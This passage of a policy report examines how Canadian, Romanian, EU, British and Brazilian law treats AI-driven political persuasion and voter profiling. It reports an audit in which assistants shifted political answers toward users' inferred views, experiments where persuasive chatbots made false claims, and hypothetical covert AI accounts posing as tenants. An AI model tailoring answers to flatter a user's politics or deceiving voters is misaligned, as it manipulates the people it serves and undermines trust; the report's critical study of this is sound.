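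A Canadian voter therefore has very little control over a federal party's guess about her politics. The CCLA, a civil liberties group, noted that the British Columbia appeal was still pending when the Senate amended the bill. The retroactive exemption removed most of what was at stake in that appeal. Privacy laws do cover provincial parties in two provinces, British Columbia and Quebec, according to Bennett (2026), a political scientist whose expert opinion the complainants had used. A voter in Vancouver might therefore be able to inspect a database kept by a provincial party, but not the same database kept by a federal party.

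Critics can still argue that Part 4 violates section 3 of the Canadian Charter, which guarantees the right to vote. Courts have read this as a right to meaningful participation in elections. Two advocacy groups made this argument to the Senate. To succeed in court, they would have to show that weak data protection interferes with voting itself, and evidence about persuasion might help. Matthew Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia told senators that an AI agent could use a thousand points of data to influence a person's vote, but this was a prediction rather than a measured effect. Critics are also asking Parliament to act. OpenMedia's *Our Data Isn't Political Currency* (2026) promotes a petition, with more than 18,400 signatures, to bring all parties under privacy law.

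Governments can also limit the data they release, which avoids some of the difficulty in both countries. In *Sorrell*, the Court distinguished records in private hands from information held by the state. In October 2026, an Alberta judge rejected an opposition challenge and allowed the provincial government to cut the voter information it gives parties to the bare minimum, as Farrell (2026) reports in *Alberta judge rejects NDP court challenge on voter list changes*. The rule applies to all provincial parties, though it presumably has the least effect on those that already have good files of their own.

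### Romania: annulling an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with just under 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then validated the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence notes on the campaign. On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the Court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

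Romania's Constitutional Court relied on its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. It found that the campaign had distorted voters' free choice and the candidates' equality of opportunity, mainly because of the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, the abuse of social media algorithms to promote one candidate aggressively, and undeclared funding. The intelligence notes described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also reported that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to accounts promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

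None of this depended on a party's file of voters' political opinions. Coordinated accounts and paid influencers can promote a candidate to everyone, and the platform's recommendation system then determines who sees the videos. That system uses personal data, but the Court did not find that anyone had unlawfully profiled voters' politics. The Court mentioned AI but did not identify an AI system or message that had changed votes. A strict ban on political profiling might not have affected most of the campaign.

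A data limit applies before anyone is persuaded, protects each person separately and leaves the votes alone. Annulment comes afterwards and discards every vote. In Romania, that meant more than nine million votes, including those of people who never opened TikTok. Annulment therefore needs much stronger proof. In Spain, the Ombudsman could win without showing that a party had manipulated anyone, but a court that cancels an election should have good reason to think that the irregularities could have changed its result.

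The Romanian court did not try to measure how many votes the unlawful promotion won for Georgescu. He finished almost four percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate. For the promotion to have put him in the second round, it must have won him roughly one in six of his votes if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, or about half as many if they would all have backed the third-placed candidate. This is possible for a little-known candidate whose support rose so quickly, but counting accounts and payments does not establish it.

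Elena Lasconi, the centre-right candidate who was due to face Georgescu in the second round, called the decision an attack on democracy. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said that Romania had acted on flimsy suspicions. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for one of the suspicious influencer campaigns to the governing National Liberal Party, which complicated the account of a Russian operation. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, did not rule on the Romanian decision but issued general standards in January 2025. It advised that courts should cancel elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence, which the public and the candidates cannot check. It also noted that it is hard to prove that an online campaign affected a result.

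Georgescu also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible because the European Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures, not a presidency of this kind. Romanian authorities barred him from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

### Whose right was at risk

The US Supreme Court treated the speaker's right as the one under threat. It also gave weight to willing listeners, noting that some Vermont doctors found targeted visits very helpful. The state could invoke the interests of the people whose records were at issue, but it had to prove that the law served those interests. If Elena's records were at issue, she would depend on her state to write a law general enough to survive a constitutional challenge.

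The judge in British Columbia began with the individual voter's autonomy, but that did not settle who could legislate to protect it. Once Parliament had used its own power over federal elections, his concern for autonomy did not give voters a right to see the files parties held on them. The Canadian result owes more to parties writing their own rules than to any judicial finding that their freedom of speech outweighs voters' privacy.

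The Romanian court was protecting the electorate as a whole and the candidates' right to compete on equal terms. An individual voter did not need to show that anyone had used her data or changed her mind, and showing that no one had would not have saved her vote.

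## Which AI persuasion systems the rules reach

The GDPR restricts the use of data on political opinions in any medium, whether a party sends letters or runs a chatbot. Three newer EU laws add rules on political advertising, online platforms and AI systems. The advertising rules are written for finished messages shown to a chosen audience. A chatbot writes a new message for each person, and the person often starts the conversation, so it can be hard to tell which rules apply.

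### What counts as political advertising

The European Union's Political Advertising Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising*, 2024) defines political advertising as preparing, placing, promoting, publishing, delivering or disseminating a message by any means. A message counts if it comes from a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a campaign organisation, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or a legislative process. The activity must also be part of an advertising campaign, an organisation's in-house work, or something people normally do for pay. The definition applies whether a person or a language model wrote the message.

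The definition excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity, editorial content that no third party has paid for, and official information about how to vote.

The inclusion of in-house work matters because a party can run a chatbot with its own staff and never buy advertising space. However, European Union legislators explained in the preamble that only the targeting rules apply to it. The duties to label an advertisement, name its sponsor and publish its cost apply only when somebody provides political advertising as a service.

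### The conditions for targeting

Under the regulation, targeting means using personal data to address an advertisement only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them. The same conditions apply to "ad-delivery techniques", such as a platform's algorithm that looks for the users most likely to respond. Online political advertising may use either only if:

1. the controller collected the data from the person concerned, which excludes a data broker's file;
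2. the person gave explicit consent to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
3. the technique involves no profiling with special-category data.

The ban on profiling with special-category data is stricter than the GDPR. In most EU countries, the GDPR would let a party score Elena's political opinions if she explicitly consented. The legislators wrote that nobody may rely on the GDPR's exceptions to use such profiling in online political advertising, so neither Elena's consent nor a national law like Ireland's would let the party use her score there. The ban also covers political categories inferred from ordinary data, whether or not they are correct and whatever the party calls them, so relabelling Elena's score "housing segment B" would not avoid it.

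A party must also ask for Elena's consent even if she has already made the data public. If she refuses, the service must offer her an equivalent version without political advertising.

The regulation bans targeting people who are at least a year below the voting age. Where that age is 18, a party may not target a 16-year-old but may target someone aged 17 and a half who has consented. The ban applies only if the controller knows the person's age with reasonable certainty, and the controller need not collect more data to find out.

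Parties and other non-profit bodies may still write to their members, former members and subscribers using the details those people provided. This exemption does not apply if the sender uses personal data to choose who receives a message or which message each person receives. A party can therefore send all its members the same newsletter, but it must meet the ordinary conditions before using a model to write each member a different one based on the membership file.

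The three conditions apply only to online advertising. If national law lets a party keep a file on Elena's opinions, the party may still use it to decide whether to send a canvasser to her door.

### The ban on sensitive profiling by platforms

The Digital Services Act is the EU's general law on online intermediaries. Since February 2024, Article 26 has banned online platforms, apart from small ones, from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special-category data. The ban applies even if the person consents, and it covers commercial advertisements too, so a social network may not use someone's inferred political opinions to target them with shoe advertisements.

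The ban binds the platform rather than the campaign. Here, a platform is a service that stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or forum. A party's own website and text messages do not normally do this. The ban covers only advertisements, which somebody pays the platform to promote, so it does not apply to users' ordinary posts.

### Manipulation and high-risk systems under the AI Act

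The AI Act regulates AI systems by their risk and bans a few practices outright. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

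The manipulation ban does not depend on personal data, so it could reach a chatbot that has no profile of the user. A chatbot that gave tenants a false polling date to keep them at home would be a strong candidate for the ban, but one that argued for a rent freeze with accurate figures would not be, however many people it persuaded. The ban is harder to apply to a chatbot that persuades with many false claims although nobody told it to deceive, as some did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It is also unclear whether casting a vote because of a false claim counts as significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* criticises the Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions for lacking concrete examples about elections.

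Article 5 also bans systems that infer an individual's political opinions from biometric data. This rules out facial-recognition software like Kosinski's.

Other persuasion systems are legal but may be "high-risk". This category includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum, if people are directly exposed to the output, so software that schedules rallies does not qualify. Whoever develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market or into service (the "provider") must assess and reduce its risks and make sure it performs accurately and as intended.

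The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place a system in this category based on the purpose its provider intends, including any purpose the provider advertises, regardless of whether the system changes any votes. Trying to persuade people not to vote counts as much as trying to win their support. The Commission also describes political influencing as a legitimate activity that the category is not meant to restrict. A high-risk chatbot could therefore be very persuasive and still comply with all the rules.

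The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. France will hold its spring 2027 presidential election before they apply. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not bind courts.

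People must already be told when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Act's transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. Providers' separate duty to mark AI-generated content started on 2 December, after a postponement that VdA describes.

### Five systems

| System | Likely controller | Personal data | What clearly applies | Main gap or doubt |
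|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online advertisement written by a language model | Party and publisher jointly | Data for choosing the audience; none needed for writing | Labels, targeting conditions, and the platform ban if a platform shows it | The label need not mention that AI wrote the text |
| Party's chatbot on its own website | Party | Whatever the visitor types | GDPR; notice that it is an AI | Whether adapting a reply counts as targeting |
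| Two-way AI text campaign | Party, usually with the vendor as processor | Phone number, replies, perhaps a score | GDPR; notice that it is an AI | Whether an ordinary text message is "online" |
| Covert AI accounts in a forum | Whoever runs them | Users' posts and what they suggest | GDPR; labels if somebody pays for the posts | Unpaid operators, and finding out who they are |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Developer | Conversations, stored memories and inferences | GDPR; notice that it is an AI | Usually no sponsor; unclear high-risk status |

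### A paid advertisement written by a language model

Suppose Elena's party pays a news site to show her an advertisement for the rent freeze, and a language model wrote the text. The site must label it as political advertising and name the sponsor and the election. If the party and the site used personal data to target it, they must also tell her which groups they targeted, which categories of data they used, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement. The party and the site would normally be joint controllers of that data.

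Those rules do not require the label to indicate that AI wrote the text. The AI Act separately requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A party that reads its advertisements before running them can probably use this exception.

The European Commission also excludes software that only drafts political advertisements from the high-risk category, because the party reviews and delivers the text. It includes software that optimises who sees the advertisements. The regulatory burden therefore falls on the choice of audience, although a model may have made the message much more persuasive.

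If the party publishes 300 variants, each probably needs its own notice, because the regulation treats every published instance as an advertisement. These notices will go into a public repository. The European Commission launched a pilot version of it on 12 October 2026. A journalist could then check the notices for the contradictory promises that noyb complained about.

The rules fit this case well, but it has become less common on the largest platforms. Meta no longer accepts political advertisements in the EU, and Google announced in November 2024 that it would also stop accepting them there.

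### A party's chatbot on its own website

Now suppose Elena opens the party's website and asks its chatbot what a rent freeze would do for her. She mentions that she has always voted Green. The party is the controller, and the company that supplies the model is normally its processor.

Her remark reveals a political opinion, so the party needs her explicit consent, or another Article 9 exception, even to use it in a reply.

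Under the draft guidelines, this chatbot is high-risk. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example, a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters in a simulated political dialogue. The party may have to carry out the provider's duties itself, because whoever uses a general-purpose system determines its specific use and may take on the provider's obligations if that use is high-risk (DLA Piper, 2026). A party that instructs a general-purpose model to win votes therefore cannot assume that the model's developer has met those obligations.

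It is less clear how the Political Advertising Regulation applies. The chatbot's replies are messages that a political actor produces in-house, so they seem to be political advertising. On a literal reading of the Regulation, an adapted reply is also targeting, because the chatbot uses personal data to address a message to one person. The party would then need Elena's separate consent for political advertising. If the chatbot used her voting history to assess what might persuade her, that would be profiling with special-category data, which would be unlawful even with her consent.

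On a narrower reading, targeting means choosing who receives an advertisement, so Elena, who opened the chat herself, was not targeted. The preamble gives this reading some support because it describes targeting as addressing or excluding people, "usually with tailored content", which suggests that tailoring accompanies the selection of recipients but is not targeting by itself.

The narrower reading seems better for a chatbot that only answers what a visitor asks. Otherwise the chatbot would have to ignore the most relevant thing Elena had told it. But the narrower reading is much weaker if the party recognises her when she logs in and gives the chatbot her score before she types anything. The legislators wanted to stop campaigns from sorting people and exploiting what they know about them, and a stored profile allows this whether the party contacts Elena or she contacts the party. The European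 Commission's October 2025 guidelines deal mainly with identifying political advertising and with transparency, so they are unlikely to settle which reading applies.

### A two-way text campaign

When the party sends Elena a text she didn't request, it has clearly selected her to receive it. If it got her number from a broker, it violates the requirement that the data come from her. If it chose her because of her political score, it violates the ban on profiling, even if she gave it her number and agreed to receive texts.

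A party might try to avoid both problems by texting everyone on its own contact list. This may still count as targeting, since a phone number is personal data and each text goes to a specific person. The exemption for newsletters to members and subscribers supports this view, because legislators would hardly have needed it if writing to a list of known people were not targeting.

All this assumes that the text message is "online" advertising. A WhatsApp message clearly counts because it travels over the internet. An ordinary SMS uses the telephone network, and the regulation's list of definitions does not include "online". If SMS counts, the EU's consent requirement would take precedence over the Spanish rule that lets parties text voters without prior consent. If it does not, a party could avoid the targeting conditions by using SMS, though the GDPR would still apply.

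Whether the labelling rules apply depends on who runs the software. The European Union regulation exempts electronic messages and telephone calls only if no political advertising service is involved, so it does not require a party that runs its own chatbot to label the messages it sends Elena. It probably does require a label if the party hires a vendor whose model writes the replies, because that vendor directly influences the content. Vendors of purely ancillary services, such as computer support, do not count as providing political advertising services.

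The full transparency rules would be awkward to apply to a conversation. If every reply counted as an advertisement, the vendor might have to publish thousands of them in the public repository, and they could hint at what each voter had said. A single notice for the whole campaign would be more sensible, but the legislators wrote the rules for individual advertisements.

American campaigns usually have a person send the opening text. In the EU, this would not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is on the list. The Commission would also treat several AI systems as one if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, so a party could not avoid that category by buying its scoring and texting software separately and then connecting them.

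It is less clear whether the rules cover software that only scores voters, since voters never see its output. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* asks the Commission to clarify that voter analysis is high-risk when it feeds directly into messages to voters.

### Covert AI accounts in a forum

Suppose somebody runs fifty AI accounts in a housing forum, each posing as an ordinary tenant. The software reads old posts and replies to users who seem undecided about a rent freeze. Whoever set this up is the controller because they, not the forum hosting the posts, decided to analyse users' politics.

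If a party runs the accounts or pays a firm to run them, the posts are political advertising. A paid firm would have to label the posts and name the party, which would defeat the purpose of covert accounts. The operator would still need users' consent to target them, even though their own posts are public. But it could argue that a reply in an open thread is not targeting, since everyone in the forum can read it. A private message would more clearly count as targeting.

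The rules are harder to apply to an unpaid enthusiast, who could say that the accounts express his own opinions in a personal capacity. The legislators listed factors that help identify such opinions, including whether the person regularly campaigns, writes on behalf of someone else or addresses an indefinite number of people. Posts from fifty invented tenants are hard to describe as one man's personal opinion, but the factors do not include the use of automated accounts. The forum has no duty to label posts that users upload without payment.

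Under the AI Act, running AI accounts that pose as humans is deceptive, but the manipulation ban also requires impaired decisions and significant harm. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI applies more clearly, although it falls on the system's provider. An operator who builds the accounts from a general-purpose model may have become the provider of a new system. The high-risk category covers advocacy groups as well as parties, but an operator running fifty covert accounts is unlikely to complete a risk assessment for them.

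The practical problem is to find the operator. In Romania, it remained disputed who had paid for the TikTok promotion.

### General-purpose assistants

When Elena asks an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about rent freezes, normally no party or sponsor is behind the answer and nobody has paid for it. The developer did not design the assistant to influence her vote, so the answer is probably not political advertising. That would change if a party paid for a favourable mention.

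The assistant's status under the AI Act is less clear. The European Commission wrote in its draft that a high-risk system must be aimed at electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". It added that general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards are not high-risk, and gave the example of a chatbot that says it cannot give voting advice. This might imply that a chatbot without such safeguards is high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft that way but calls the point "somewhat buried" and wants the Commission to state which safeguards suffice.

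That reading is open to doubt, because the Commission also wrote that a system cannot be high-risk if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. A missing safeguard does not prove an intention. However, the draft classifies applications that match a voter's views to the closest party as high-risk, and an assistant does much the same if it answers "Who should I vote for?"

### How assistants treat users whose politics they can infer

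*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether assistants change their answers according to a user's politics. The experiment consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism, and pineapple on pizza as a harmless control.

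In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view over seven messages of small talk. On abortion, for example, the views ran from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for an answer. In other conversations, used as a baseline, the user asked without revealing a view. Each combination of system, topic and view had 50 conversations.

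On the political topics, the user then asked the system to place him or her on a scale from 0 to 10. The users had stated opinions on the topic but no party or general ideology, yet all six systems placed them in the right order on abortion, Catalonia and climate change. Each step in the assigned view moved the estimate by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

Two language models scored the answers. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as declining to take a position.

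| System | Share of abortion answers that took no position | Range of average positions across user views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma | 100% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and moved towards the user's view, although its answers to strongly conservative users were middling on average. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Grok's positions were conservative on average and more so with conservative users, even on gun control, which the users had not mentioned before. Every system moved towards the user's taste in pizza, so Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. Five of the six systems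 kept the same position on climate change and Nazism with every user.

The abortion averages for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok come from the minority of answers in which those systems took a position. When Timoneda scored every missing answer in the way that weakened the result most, only GPT's accommodation on abortion remained. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also the two scorers, but the main results held using either one's scores alone.

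The audit measured what the systems wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. An assistant that agrees with a user is more likely to confirm an opinion than to reverse it. The users never asked how to vote, so the results do not show which systems have the safeguard the Commission describes. But they do show that an assistant can infer a person's politics and act on that without a campaign file. The user cannot detect this from one conversation, because the difference is visible only when someone compares that conversation with another user's.

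The behaviour can also change with an update. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A regulator who had tested only Grok 3 would have learned little about how Grok 4.3 behaves.

### Whether an assistant may remember a political view

Timoneda's systems could use only the current conversation. Many assistants can also store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. Suppose Elena asks one for help with a letter to her landlord and mentions that she will vote for the party that promises a rent freeze. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on what the developer does with the remark:

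- **Using it in the same reply.** The developer is processing a political opinion and needs an Article 9 exception. It could argue that she agreed to this use by including the remark in her request, but whether that amounts to explicit consent is debatable.
- **Storing it.** If Elena writes "remember this", she comes close to giving explicit consent. If the assistant saves the remark automatically, she has agreed to nothing by making it. A clear question about political views when she switches memory on would be safer than a general one about "personalisation".
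- **Using it in a later conversation.** If she asks a neutral question about housing policy a month later and the answer favours her party, her consent must have covered that use. Someone who wants the assistant to remember her politics for drafting letters may not want it to shape what she learns about an election.
- **Choosing advertisements.** This is a new purpose that needs new consent. For political advertisements, even that would not permit profiling with her political opinion.

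She wrote the remark in a private chat, so she has not made it public. The Digital Services Act may not protect her, because an assistant that answers one person privately does not obviously spread users' content to the public. A developer could therefore argue that the Act's ban on sensitive profiling does not cover commercial advertisements beside her chats, though the GDPR would still require her explicit consent.

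### What developers' policies cover

Timoneda identifies two documents as the most explicit rules that developers have published on political answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic published a method for measuring even-handedness in November 2025, with scores for its own and competing models. Neither document states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Even if both companies followed their published rules on the content of answers, their models could still answer some users more readily than others.

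When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it was steering the model away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. That is close to what Article 9 requires, if OpenAI treats political opinions as sensitive too. When OpenAI announced advertising tests in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics, including politics. This keeps an advertisement away from Elena's question about the rent freeze, but leaves open whether OpenAI may use her answer to an earlier question to help choose the advertisement she sees beside a recipe.

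## Enforcement by electoral commissions and data-protection authorities

European authorities have repeatedly found that campaigns or their suppliers misused voters' data, but they have usually done so long after the vote and imposed small fines or none. Brazil's electoral court can act faster because it both writes the rules on AI in campaigns and judges the cases. The biggest change to online campaigning in the EU came when Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements there, although no authority had ordered them to.

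### Who enforces which rules

An electoral commission usually checks what campaigns spend, who paid, whether election material is labelled correctly, and how campaigners behave. A data-protection authority checks whether a campaign lawfully obtained and used information about voters. In Britain, the Electoral Commission does the first job and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does the second. In Germany, the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, reviews the parties' accounts. Data-protection authorities supervise the targeting rules in the Political Advertising Regulation, as the Berlin authority (BlnBDI) explained in *Strengere Regeln für personalisierte politische Werbung im Internet* (2025).

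Suppose Elena's party pays a vendor €20,000 for a texting chatbot, leaves the payment out of its accounts, and gives the chatbot her unlawful political score. The body that audits the accounts can punish the party for omitting the payment without learning about the score. The data-protection authority can punish the party for using the score but not for hiding the payment, so each body sets a penalty only for the part of the campaign it sees.

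Some conduct falls outside the reach of both electoral commissions and data-protection authorities. If a campaign chatbot promises a tenant a rent freeze and tells her landlord there will be no freeze, it may break neither a spending rule nor a data rule. A volunteer who runs a free chatbot without a voter file gives either body very little to inspect.

Timing is also a problem for both bodies. Campaigns normally file their accounts after the vote. Data-protection authorities often wait for a complaint, and voters can't complain about a profile they don't know exists.

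### The Cambridge Analytica affair

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app, which a few hundred thousand people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends, so Kogan's company obtained data on many people who had never seen the quiz. It passed this data to Cambridge Analytica. The plan resembled the research by Kosinski and colleagues on Facebook likes, in that the quiz gave personality scores for some users and a model predicted the scores of everyone else.

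In March 2018, newspapers published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. The first estimate was that the app had harvested the data of 50 million people, but the ICO later reported 87 million. The company stopped trading in May 2018.

In Britain, the affair became linked to the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The ICO had already opened an investigation into political data analytics in May 2017, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*, and seized Cambridge Analytica's servers in 2018. The Electoral Commission was separately investigating the Leave campaigns' finances. Press coverage often conflated the two inquiries, although they concerned different laws and mostly different organisations.

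### British spending penalties and data penalties

The Electoral Commission's main case concerned Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, which had a spending limit of £7 million. A small youth group called BeLeave spent about £675,000 with AggregateIQ, a Canadian data firm that Vote Leave also used. The Commission found that the two campaigns had worked to a common plan, so the money should have counted towards Vote Leave's spending. This put Vote Leave about £449,000 over the limit.

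In July 2018 the Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave a total of £61,000, about a seventh of the amount it had overspent. The law capped the penalty for each offence at £20,000. The Commission also fined BeLeave's founder £20,000, but a court overturned that fine a year later. It fined Leave.EU, a rival Leave campaign, £70,000 for overspending and filing inaccurate returns, which a court later reduced slightly. The Commission found no evidence that Leave.EU had paid Cambridge Analytica for work on the referendum.

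None of these penalties depended on how AggregateIQ chose the people who saw the advertisements. The Commission would have reached the same finding about Vote Leave if BeLeave had spent the £675,000 on campaigning that involved no targeting.

In July 2018 the UK Information Commissioner's Office announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect users' information and for not being open about how others harvested it. That was the maximum under the old data-protection law, and Facebook eventually paid it without admitting liability. Under the GDPR, which began to apply too late for this case, the maximum would have been 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $1.6 billion.

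The ICO's other fines from this period were smaller:

- Emma's Diary, a service for new parents, paid £140,000 for supplying the records of more than a million people for the Labour Party's 2017 election mailing. The ICO fined the supplier, not the party.
- Vote Leave paid £40,000 for sending almost 200,000 text messages without being able to prove consent.
- Leave.EU and an insurance company with the same owner paid £120,000 between them over marketing emails.

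These fines were for poor security, undisclosed data sharing and unsolicited messages. None was imposed on a campaign for estimating people's political opinions, the practice that had made Cambridge Analytica notorious.

In July 2018 the ICO also sent 11 political parties warning letters and notices requiring them to accept audits. The audits found that the Conservative Party had bought estimates of about ten million voters' ethnic origin and religion, which a supplier had derived from their names. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, told MPs in January 2021 that this was illegal. The party had deleted the data, and the ICO did not fine it. The party would have had a stronger defence if it had bought estimates of how people would vote, because the British exception for parties covers those.

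### What the Commissioner concluded about Cambridge Analytica's abilities

The ICO (2020) ended its investigation on 2 October 2020 with a letter to a parliamentary committee. Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham wrote that the last of the evidence had hardly changed her office's understanding. She had found that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the EU referendum beyond some early enquiries about data held by the UK Independence Party.

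IIC's *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes her as saying that the company's methods were mainly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate on anyone else. This matters because a campaign already knows the traits of the people in its training data and buys the model to predict everyone else's. Staff at the company also had doubts about the models' accuracy. The company advertised that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration.

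The headline about "no evidence" of misuse is misleading. According to DIGIT, Denham also wrote that Cambridge Analytica's poor data practices would probably have led to further action if the company had stayed in business. A critic of the coverage points out in *Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2020) that the letter answered a committee's specific questions and was not a full official report. The critic adds that informed investigators had never alleged that Cambridge Analytica ran the Leave campaign's data operation, so clearing the company of that did not exonerate the campaigns.

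The ICO never established whether the data changed votes. Denham had written in her November 2018 report that "we may never know", as quoted in SCL's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). She did not need to establish this, because collecting people's data unlawfully is an offence against them whether or not the resulting advertisement works. Her findings weaken the popular story that a uniquely powerful firm swung an election, but they also give reason for concern about the future, because any party can use ordinary methods. The letter is of little help in understanding current language models, which do not need quiz answers to learn from.

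In the blog post *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, Denham (2020) emphasized the investigation's effect on public awareness, writing that the use of people's data had become "a dinner table topic". Raising awareness is an achievement, but it is not the same as stopping the practice.

### Brazil's rules on AI campaigning

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, organises elections, issues binding campaign rules and judges electoral disputes. A separate data-protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the general data-protection law, which treats political opinions as sensitive data. The TSE's working group on the 2026 rules included an official who handled liaison with the ANPD, so the two bodies had at least a regular point of contact.

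TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) set the rules for the municipal elections of October 2024:

- A campaign must label images, sound and video made with AI and name the technology it used.
- It may use a chatbot or an avatar to communicate with voters if it labels it, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.
- Nobody may use a deepfake to help or harm a candidate, even with the permission of the person shown. The penalty includes losing the candidacy or the seat.
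- Platforms that sell political advertising must keep a public repository with each advertisement's content, price, sponsor and audience characteristics, updated in real time.
- Campaigns must give voters a contact channel for questions about their data and normally name a data-protection officer. In municipalities with fewer than 200,000 voters they need only the channel.

The TSE's standing rules also forbid bulk instant messages to people who have not consented. If Elena lived in São Paulo, a party could not lawfully send her mass WhatsApp messages without her consent, even if its chatbot had only her phone number.

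On 2 March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously adopted *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) for that October's general election. It prohibits new AI-made content showing a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labelled. Platforms must write compliance plans with measurable indicators to get the accreditation they need to sell political advertising. Judges may also reverse the burden of proof when digital manipulation is too hard for the complainant to prove. The accused must then show how and at what stage they used AI, and that the information is true.

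The boldest rule bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates or parties, even if the user asks. They also may not express an electoral preference or favour a side indirectly through automated replies. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the rule was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions.

This settles a question that the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act leave open. An assistant in Brazil must refuse to tell Elena how to vote, whatever its developer intended and whether or not it has a profile of her. She could presumably still ask what each candidate proposes on rents, though the provider would have to consider the order in which the assistant presented the proposals and how sympathetically it described them. The ban on indirect favouring might also cover an assistant that leans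 towards each user's politics, as some did in Timoneda's audit. But a court would need to compare many conversations to detect this leaning, and the reversed burden of proof applies to synthetic content, not to hidden profiles.

### How Brazil's electoral courts have applied the rules

The Brazilian rules left some doubt about which AI videos were legal. The deepfake ban covers the image or voice of a fictional person, yet campaigns may use labelled avatars. The rules also include a 72-hour ban on labelled content, which would be unnecessary if every AI-made video of a candidate were already illegal.

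The court was still considering the ban on deepfakes after the campaign had started. It debated deepfakes in mid-August 2026 (Richter, 2026, *TSE debate combate à disseminação de deepfake nas eleições*). On 1 September it took up the ban in a judgment that could affect more than 50 cases (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*). The cases included videos that simulated endorsements and reports of polls that did not exist.

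Researchers at a Brazilian election observatory and the legal database Jusbrasil counted 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports that such decisions rose 356% in 2026, to about four and a half times the number in the comparison period. The courts are clearly using their powers, but these figures don't establish whether campaigners made fewer deepfakes as a result, since the number of decisions also rises when there are more deepfakes, more candidates or keener lawyers.

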